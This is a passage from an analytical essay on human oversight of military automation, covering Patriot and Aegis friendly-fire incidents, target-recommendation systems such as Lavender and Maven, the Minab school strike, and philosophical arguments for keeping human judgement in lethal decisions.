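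Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with officers in the middle and later stages of their careers, the people most likely to supervise these systems or command those who do. Tests with current AI models are also lacking. The aircraft advice and the robot's verdicts were scripted, and the triage programs used simple rules. Anthropic's test with hired software testers used a current AI agent, but the testers were approving code, not attacks. A modern model could also generate arguments for its recommendation and responses to the operator's objections, which might help her find its mistakes or might make her more confident in wrong recommendations.

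### More time, or an earlier decision

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings argues that trying to preserve human judgement in the last few seconds is largely misguided, because operators who face time pressure, too much information and life-and-death decisions are very far from meaningful human control. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. For fixed targets, she would place human control at the point where a senior official approves the target, days or weeks before the attack, and then require proof that the weapon can identify the target better than a person could.

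This would remove the deadline, but the experiments give less reason to think it would stop people from deferring to a recommendation. Participants in the drone missions had unlimited time to decide and still deferred, in most disagreements, to a robot whose advice was random. Planners with a week to spare can look for independent evidence, which those participants couldn't do, but only if they use the week for that. In Cummings's example, the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the planners had faulty maps, and several stages of review failed to catch the error.

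## Human supervision of missile defence

Cummings argues that people should decide early and leave the last seconds to the weapon. Missile defence has worked roughly like this for decades. People choose beforehand what to protect, what counts as a threat and whether the software may fire by itself. When something approaches, the software detects it, ranks it and can launch an interceptor within seconds, while a crew watches and can stop the launch.

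### Modes and firing orders

CSET compares Patriot, which the US Army uses on land, with Aegis, which the US Navy uses on cruisers and destroyers. The two systems have similar settings, and both follow objects by radar and keep a *track* of each one, which is a record of its movement.

| What the software does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | One automatic identification mode | Separate rules for querying aircraft, assigning identities and deleting false tracks |
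| Picks out threats, but a person must order the shot | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Fires at threats that meet set conditions unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

An Aegis crew can let software clear weather clutter off the screen while still deciding for themselves what each aircraft is. Patriot gives its crew fewer choices. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", in which operators can influence an engagement at only a few points.

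Goalkeeper, a Dutch-designed 30 mm gun, protects a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. In automatic mode it searches for threats, tracks them, fires and moves on to the next one. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so the crew's main decision is when to switch that mode on.

Crews also work under firing orders, summarised in The Strategy Bridge, a military journal. Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only if it comes under fire. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire at what it has positively identified as enemy, and under *weapons free*, at anything it hasn't identified as friendly. A unit may therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Even weapons hold relies on the unit to recognise an attack correctly, because it permits fire in self-defence.

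The crew can still correct an identification, approve or stop a shot, and abort an interceptor in flight. A computer can predict where a missile will land, but commanders decide which areas are worth an interceptor. In the 2003 Iraq war, for example, Patriot units let six Iraqi missiles fall because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

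### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado aircraft descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

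The crew had a minute, more than the 35 seconds that the harbour operator needed for one speedboat, but they lacked information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for one type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. According to FlightGlobal, the crew were also monitoring up to 50 tracks.

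The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a real missile could have killed the crew while they waited, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British inquiry found eight contributory factors:

- classification criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have
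- rules of engagement that did too little to protect a misclassified aircraft
- firing doctrine and training
- the battery's isolation
- its IFF procedures
- the Tornado's faulty IFF
- the planning of aircraft routes
- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

All eight were in place before the crew's minute began. Prior control had failed at several points, and the crew's approval did not make up for those failures. That approval was probably a real step, since the crew launched the missile themselves. CSET also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person confirmed a wrongly identified track while the system was in semi-automatic mode.

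US Central Command's investigation put more emphasis on the aircraft. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it blamed the failed IFF and found that the missile crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the shot. A correct IFF reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but silence doesn't show that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's power supply may have failed. Rules that treat silence as a sign of hostility will eventually lead a crew to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

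### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down a British Tornado jet, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and seconds later a second battery reported the same missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If each battery independently produced a false track once in a thousand times, both would do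 so once in a million, but if the same interference affected both, the second report would add almost no evidence that the missile was real.

The officer in charge at the battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare them, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the software fired an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker found one of the F/A-18s. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the launch less than ten seconds before the impact killed him.

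Official summaries differ slightly from Hawley's version. Central Command said that the batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile, and the Post wrote that the command centre ordered the launch. The wording quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted news story, is closer to Hawley's version. In that wording, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and soldiers violated the procedures for doing so.

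According to Hawley, the safeguard failed because it reused a control that had another purpose. "Ready" sounded like a preparation, but when the software was in automatic mode, it approved firing. The 757 pilots made a similar mistake when they accepted an instruction without foreseeing how the automation would carry it out. A separate control labelled "permit firing" would have taken no more time to use and would have been much harder to misunderstand.

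### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. The board also found three shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a war with nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

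The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles. Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000. Over 41,000 flights, it raises about four false alarms, so with nine real missiles about 31% of all alarms are false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the software would still have raised about four false alarms, but they would have made up fewer than one in 200 of the total. An instruction to trust the system could therefore be sensible against 900 missiles but reckless against nine.

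According to Hawley, engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and letting a warhead through would be catastrophic. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came out of the war confident, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and afterwards cut its crews' training and experience level.

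Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He blames the Army's drill-based training and its trust in the machine more than the two crews, who did what they had been taught. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is effectively fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

As an immediate remedy in 2003, the Air Force, which controlled the airspace, let Patriot batteries fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was the strictest form of approval, and Hawley thinks it practically removed Patriot from the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

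Later the Army added checks before firing and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the software's identifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training substantially, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. The Defense Science Board had recommended more operator control, which Hawley's experience suggests is only a partial remedy, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute. A data link would probably have helped the Tornado crew more than an additional manual control.

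### The Vincennes, and two ways to train a crew

In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The crew chose the target, not the software. CSET says that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received an intelligence warning of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark. The crew seem to have interpreted the data to fit the attack they were expecting.

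*Machine Failing* (2024) disputes that the machine was sound and only the crew was at fault. It traces both this case and the Patriot shootdowns partly to how the military buys and develops software. Both explanations can be true, because a computer may hold the correct altitude but display it in a way that makes it hard for a frightened sailor to tell whether the number is rising or falling.

CSET compares Patriot and Aegis to show that organisations can set up similar machines very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training rewarded speed and trust, which encouraged automation bias. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, and can do so by hand even when the software is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) might be faulty and told crews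 to have as many other units as possible check a contact.

Despite this scepticism, the manual said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed this advice would distrust the equipment but still treat the lack of a correct reply as hostile. For an aircraft with a broken transponder, the Navy's rule could lead to the same outcome as the Army's.

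### The Gettysburg, and friendly fire in 2026

The Navy's approach failed again on 22 December 2024 in the Red Sea. Hours after American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, having misidentified the first as an anti-ship missile. That jet's crew ejected before the interceptor hit, and the second interceptor passed just behind the other jet.

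The Navy published its inquiry in December 2025. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the crew falsely believed both were working. Some thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing and that a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

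Human approval did not prevent a bad decision when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet. The captain decided to fire, and the inquiry called that decision "neither responsible nor prudent", according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew also failed to use their power to stop the attack in time. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute.

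Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. The Navy's response is partial evidence against this. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected other Aegis ships, spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. However, it made these changes after losing an aircraft, 33 years after its own manual had warned crews about faulty IFF.

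Two shootdowns in 2026 suggest that taking the decision away from a missile battery's software would not end friendly fire, though neither is evidence about automatic missile defence. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed this to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that suspicion had fallen on at least one Kuwaiti fighter. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reported that an American F-16 was lost in the Middle East on 4 December after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

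### The shots that nobody fired

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18%, which is terrible for a system trusted with decisions to fire. The danger to a pilot on an average flight was much lower, at about one in 20,000, because there were 41,000 flights. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 52%.

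Neither figure measures whether supervision works. That would require counting how often the software proposed a wrong shot and how often the crew stopped it. An embedded reporter's account in the AI Incident Database describes Patriot operators in 2003 looking at false missile tracks and wondering whether they were real. Since there were so few engagements, crews probably chose not to fire at some of those tracks, but a decision not to fire rarely leads to an inquiry. Investigators therefore learn much more about the failures of human supervision than about its successes.

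A few accidents can still prove that a particular failure is possible. The Vincennes shootdown shows that a human decision doesn't always prevent misidentification, and the F/A-18 shootdown shows that a second look doesn't either. But these accidents can't establish that the Navy's method is safer than the Army's, because the two services fought in different places against different threats, and nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each correctly left alone. Hawley makes a similar distinction when he says that specialists can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce, but not how many or when.

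### Open water and crowded air

Prior control is easiest to justify for a gun like Goalkeeper on a ship far from other traffic. Its target is an object rather than a person, few harmless things fly low and very fast straight at a warship, and the gun has a short range. A person who set its limits an hour earlier would probably make the same decision during an attack, and asking them again would use up the seven seconds available.

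The Vincennes and the Gettysburg were both at sea, so being at sea doesn't by itself make the case easy. The Vincennes was near an airliner's route, and the Gettysburg was protecting a carrier whose own jets approached it every day. Both ships fired missiles with a much longer range than a gun, so they could hit more aircraft by mistake. Over land, there may be airports, aircraft from several armies, and people below whom debris could hurt.

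The earlier rule for treating silence as approval, pW < (1 − p)L, shows how crowded airspace affects the choice between automatic fire and requiring approval. If two engagements in 11 are wrong, p is 2/11, and automatic fire does less harm on average only if a wrongful shot is less than 4.5 times as bad as a missile that gets through. A commander could reasonably judge that this condition holds for a missile that might carry chemicals into a camp of several thousand soldiers, but almost nobody would for a rocket heading towards a half-empty depot beside an airliner's route. The estimate of p is very rough, and requiring approval helps only if the crew would catch the mistake, but the commander still has to make this comparison before choosing the mode.

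Commanders can reduce the danger in crowded airspace by giving returning aircraft safe corridors, as the Defense Science Board recommended, or by allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, which descend faster and more steeply than airliners. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were already in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, but they engaged a false missile track.

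## Software that proposes targets to a human decision-maker

Unlike missile-defence crews, whose deadlines depend on the enemy, officers who plan air strikes often set their own, because a barracks will usually still be there tomorrow and they can choose how many targets to attack this week. These officers increasingly use *target-recommendation systems*, software that sorts data and proposes people, places or objects to attack. A person still formally makes the mission decision by approving each strike, but only after the software has picked the candidates, ranked them and prepared the summary that the person reads.

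### From data to strike

Suppose an army is looking for the crews who fire rockets at its bases, and its software picks out a truck beside a market. The table shows how this hypothetical system would treat the driver at each stage.

| Step | What happens | What someone has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Video and phone records place the truck at a suspected rocket depot | Whose movements the army records, and how old a record may be |
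| Candidate | The software links the truck to its driver | Whether someone who delivers goods to fighters counts as one |
| Score | It rates him 74 out of 100 for his resemblance to known fighters | Which people served as examples of "fighter" |
| List | He goes on the list because the threshold is 70 | How many wrong names the army will accept |
| Human check | An officer reads his name, his score and a summary | What the officer must verify, and how quickly |
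| Strike | The army attacks him where it can find him | Who else is likely to be there |

The threshold affects how many people who aren't fighters end up on the list, even though it looks like a technical setting. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 people in a district are fighters. At a threshold of 90, the software lists 2,000 people, 100 of whom aren't fighters. At 70, it lists 6,000, of whom 1,500 aren't fighters. Lowering the threshold therefore adds 2,600 fighters and 1,400 other people, so 35% of the new names are wrong, compared with 25% of the longer list as a whole.

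Someone has to decide whether finding those 2,600 fighters justifies exposing 1,400 other people to attack. That moral judgement is as serious as the one about the Afghan apartment building. If a technician lowers the threshold because headquarters wants more targets, perhaps nobody makes it. The officer who checks the driver the next morning sees one name and may trust the list as much as before the change.

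People can settle the moral question of who counts as a fighter even earlier, when they label the training data. If engineers train the software on examples of "fighters" that include drivers and cooks, it will identify more drivers and cooks as fighters, and the engineers' tests will count these results as correct.

### Lavender

The best-known system of this kind is an Israeli program that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, according to *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its purpose was to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. The report relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to the excerpt in Progressive Hub's *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*, had served in the war and had been directly involved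 with AI that generated targets.

Sources said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. In a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was male. Common Dreams quoted another source, B., as saying that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". +972 also reported that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

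Two related systems covered other steps in the chain. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, +972 had earlier reported that Habsora proposed buildings to bomb. The other, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a person on Lavender's list came home, often to a family. That alert largely determined who else would be in danger, before any officer considered the strike.

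The army disputes this account of the human role. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but maintains that the data are only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Both accounts could technically be true, because an officer who approves a name after glancing at it for 20 seconds has still made a decision on the software's advice. The army's statement doesn't settle the important disagreement, which is over how much the officers considered.

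The six insiders' accounts are strong evidence that such checks took place, especially since outsiders have little chance of observing a secret programme. They are weaker evidence of how common the checks were, because the sources described the early weeks of the war and may not have known what other units did. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 also shared the accounts with the Guardian, but this adds only limited confirmation because both outlets relied on the same sources.

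A 2021 book suggests that short checks were part of the aim. In it, "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom +972 identified as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, described a "human bottleneck" in both finding targets and approving them. More analysts might speed up the search for targets without affecting anyone's judgement, but faster approval means that people spend less time on each target, unless the army adds approvers.

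### A thousand proposals

If an officer spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 proposals, the review takes a little over five and a half hours. At an error rate of 10%, 100 of the proposals are wrong, and the ones the officer doesn't catch remain. The last column assumes that the officer never rejects a correct proposal.

| Share of wrong proposals caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
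|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 90 | 9.1% |
| Half | 50 | 5.3% |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 1.1% |

The reported check probably belongs near the top of the table. An officer who verifies only that the target is male can catch only the wrong names that belong to women. If five of the 100 wrong names belong to women, 95 errors remain however carefully the officer looks. Anthropic's software testers, who had much less at stake, refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

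Reviewing each of 1,000 proposals for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 officers. An army that can attack 1,000 targets can probably find 21 officers. The extra time helps only if the officers can see more than the summary. If a man's cousin is carrying his old phone, the man will still look like a fighter in the summary after ten minutes, but the raw intelligence might show that the voice on the phone has changed.

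A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers catch errors independently. If the software wrongly proposes 100 people as targets, two officers who each independently catch half the errors would leave 25 of those people on the list. If both officers read the same misleading summary, they may miss the same people and leave nearly 50.

The 10% figure also excludes most of the people who might die, because it covers only people whom Lavender wrongly identified as militants, not relatives or neighbours killed beside someone it identified correctly. It also does not include correctly identified low-ranking members as errors, even if a commander who considered their cases would not have thought them worth an air strike on a home. Even a perfectly accurate list could therefore lead to many attacks that a careful person would refuse.

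### Maven

The American system, Project Maven, began by using AI to detect objects in drone video, and early users viewed the detections on whatever display they already had. Lawfare describes how a platform by the software company Palantir gradually displaced the alternatives and became the Maven Smart System. It now combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence in one interface. It can also suggest targets and help staff rank the ways to attack them, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Anthropic's language model Claude has run inside the system.

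The most striking figures about Maven come from the press and think tanks. East Post reports that about 20 people can now do work that took roughly 2,000 analysts during the Iraq War, but the origin of that comparison is unclear. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites a CSET report that small army teams could make up to "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", which is a possible rate rather than one measured in a war.

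Together, the two figures would give each decision 72 seconds of one person's attention, compared with two hours if 2,000 people did the work. Many tactical decisions matter much less than approving a strike, and software can save hours of copying coordinates between systems. But if people spent a good part of those two hours thinking, eliminating the copying could not save that much time.

The accuracy figures for Maven come from older Pentagon data, published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times. In those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The data cover object recognition by earlier software, so they don't give an error rate for the targets Maven proposed in 2026.

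Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* notes that the United States said Maven assisted its strikes of February 2024 and later accepted that a civilian died in them. NATO also bought the system. Maven's largest known use came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, acknowledged the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved the strike on a school on the war's first day.

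*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. That is about one every 48 seconds, but planners could approve fixed targets days before, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone had to judge a target. Hudson, a critic of Maven, writes that the programme supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a building as a target to displaying it on a map.

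### The school in Minab

On the first day of that war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though counts differ. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guards' naval compound next door. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, a wall had separated the school from the compound for at least nine years, and satellite images showed painted walls and sports facilities.

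Public explanations of the strike on the Iranian school come mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to newspapers, because the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings of its formal investigation in September. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the United States had opened the investigation in March. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that lawmakers demanded the findings in July.

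According to Futurism, The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. CNN reported that an agency database still listed the building as military, although it had been a school since at least 2016. The Los Angeles Times reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators concluded that others had missed the analyst's note and that the relevant computer systems weren't connected.

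Bloomberg, as summarised by Drone Wars UK, reported that staff had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, but people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government kept primary responsibility for the quality of the data put into the system. The reviewers may therefore have relied on Maven for a check that nobody had assigned to it.

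Newspapers and commentators have argued over whether people or AI caused the strike. Semafor's sources blamed people. Erfan (2026) chose the opposite headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes too far because his own summary of Bloomberg lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI. These explanations are compatible, since a person recorded the site as military, others failed to update it, and hurried reviewers apparently trusted the record partly because they expected software to find such errors. The public accounts don't establish whether Maven proposed the school.

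American forces made deadly mistakes before they widely used such systems. Crootof (2026) recalls the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there on misidentified people, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Slower planning might not have saved the school, but a reviewer with a recent satellite picture and an hour to spare would have had a good chance of noticing a playground.

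Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. If it works, it could prevent a similar strike. But it also gives reviewers more reason to expect the software to catch stale records, so the army needs to measure how many the function misses.

### More care or more targets

Supporters of these systems argue that software considers far more data about each target than an analyst could. It can compare a building with lists of protected sites, estimate the blast and suggest a smaller weapon. They add that lawyers and commanders remain involved, and that spending less time on routine work gives them more time for hard cases. These claims are plausible, and the missed note in Minab is a reason to connect databases, which computers do well. Tollast and colleagues accept that such systems could in theory identify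 targets more reliably and calculate civilian harm more accurately, but they call this vision "elusive".

The continued involvement of lawyers and commanders is a limited safeguard. Maven also drafts legal justifications for strikes, according to a Military Times report cited by Drone Wars UK, so the lawyer may start from a prepared answer too. Tollast and colleagues expect that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, armies will delegate most decisions to mid-level or even junior commanders. A junior commander may know the area better than a minister, but will usually have fewer advisers and less time.

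Whether reviewers spend the saved time on hard cases depends on how many targets the army then adds. Twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts have a total of 9,600 minutes, so with 100 targets a day they can spend 96 minutes on each. Tollast and colleagues report that one European general wants to identify 3,000 a day, which would leave just over three minutes for each. Software could help reviewers do more in those three minutes, but the evidence from Gaza and Iran suggests that armies used much of the gain to attack more targets faster, and there is little public evidence that hard cases got longer reviews.

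Speed is sometimes justified. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and the people it fires at may die if the decision to strike it is slow. Several practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that safeguards create an unacceptable risk when the enemy ignores the same rules. This argument is much weaker for a fixed building on the first day of a planned campaign, when the attacker chose the date. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that an army can't deliberately shorten the time for verification and then use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions.

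A deeper objection is that whoever prepares a decision can effectively make it, even though an officer can still reject a proposed target. She can reject only the targets that reach her, and she has to judge them from what the summary contains. If lowering the threshold for proposing targets from 90 to 70 triples the number of people the army attacks, and officers still approve almost every proposal, then the choice of threshold, rather than the officers' review, has determined who is attacked.

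Commanders could answer much of this objection by treating the threshold and the labels as mission decisions. They would set both themselves, see an estimate of how many wrong names each setting adds, and sign for the result. This form of prior control would let them apply moral judgement to thousands of cases at once, but it wouldn't replace the check on each person, because no threshold accounts for the family who happen to be at home.

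### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building the Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across its armed forces. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, calls it a decision support system for human operators. In one of POST's examples, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms it, and the software matches it to the best weapon nearby. The government has announced £1 billion for the project and promised a first version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. POST compares it with Ukraine's DELTA, which the Ukrainian government says supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

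Much of the British system was still only a plan in November 2026. In *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published on 3 November, RUSI was still asking how to turn an "ambitious concept" into a lasting capability. The Army's contribution, Asgard, is further along. A prototype was used in a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, and Computer Weekly reported contracts with 26 companies in January 2026. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* quotes a reporter who attended a briefing and described "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools" in the prototype.

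Official British policy still calls for meaningful human control, but slides that defence officials showed to industry in March 2026 emphasise automation and speed. Tollast and colleagues quote one principle as "automation by default, human by exception" and another as "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". They reply that legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps that inherently take time. Their criticism is more notable because Leonardo and Thales, two large arms manufacturers, helped to fund the paper.

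The slides are not policy, and "human by exception" could describe a sensible design in which software passes every doubtful case to a person. It could also mean that people see only the cases where the software has low confidence, so a school confidently labelled "military" would get no human review. The design matters more if ministers loosen the policy. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, said that there must always be a human in the loop but also an ability to "take the human out of the loop when required", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*.

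### Records of a real review

An approval log with a name and a time shows only that someone approved a target. To find out whether reviewers exercised judgement, an army would also have to record what each of them saw, whether they opened the raw intelligence, how long they spent, and why they approved or rejected the target. For every proposal, it would need to record the score threshold, the software version and the age of the data. Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the software's score, at least in a sample of cases.

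Patterns across many reviews would be more informative than any single review. Twenty seconds may be enough to check a tank on an empty road, so a short review doesn't prove carelessness. But reviewers who are exercising judgement should take longer over ambiguous cases and reject more proposals when more of them are wrong. If the software's threshold for proposing a target is lowered and the share of wrong proposals rises from 5% to 25%, but reviewers still reject only 1%, their checks are catching few of the additional errors.

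An army could also measure the catch rate directly by mixing proposals it knows are wrong into the reviewers' work, while blocking any strike on those targets. If it plants 50 and the reviewers stop five, they catch about a tenth, as in the top row of the earlier table. Reviewers would know that tests occur but not when, like airport screeners who are tested with images of fake weapons. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including buildings with outdated labels.

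Little of this information is public. Tollast and colleagues note that detailed data on whether checks in recent operations were sufficient are scarce, though armed forces may have their own assessments. Those assessments also need reliable information about who died. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, a review commissioned by Britain's Ministry of Defence found that systems to track and investigate civilian harm were missing, disused or unsuited to modern war. Without such systems, an army could keep full records of its reviews and still count a strike on the wrong house as a success.

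## Why a person should decide, and who answers for the result

Suppose an army tests its target reviewers and finds that they catch one error in ten, while a checking program catches nine in ten. If only accuracy matters, the army should replace the reviewers with the program. Anyone who wants a person to decide needs an argument that holds even when the person makes more mistakes. Philosophers have proposed several, based on moral reasons, respect and responsibility.

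### Acting for moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology couldn't remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the first part of their case:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write moral judgement down as rules.
2. People can't write moral judgement down as rules.
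3. Therefore, a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

In support of premise 2, they cite philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however carefully someone draws up a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a possible example from Paul Scharre, who served in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre and his colleagues didn't target her, but a machine programmed to attack lawful targets might have. Someone could add a rule about children, just as a commander could add one about life rafts, but nobody can be sure of having thought of every case.

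Premise 1 is weaker, because a machine can learn from examples instead of written rules. Philosophical Disquisitions raised this objection in 2015. It has become stronger since, because a current language model can explain why a soldier might spare the girl, even though nobody gave it a rule for that case.

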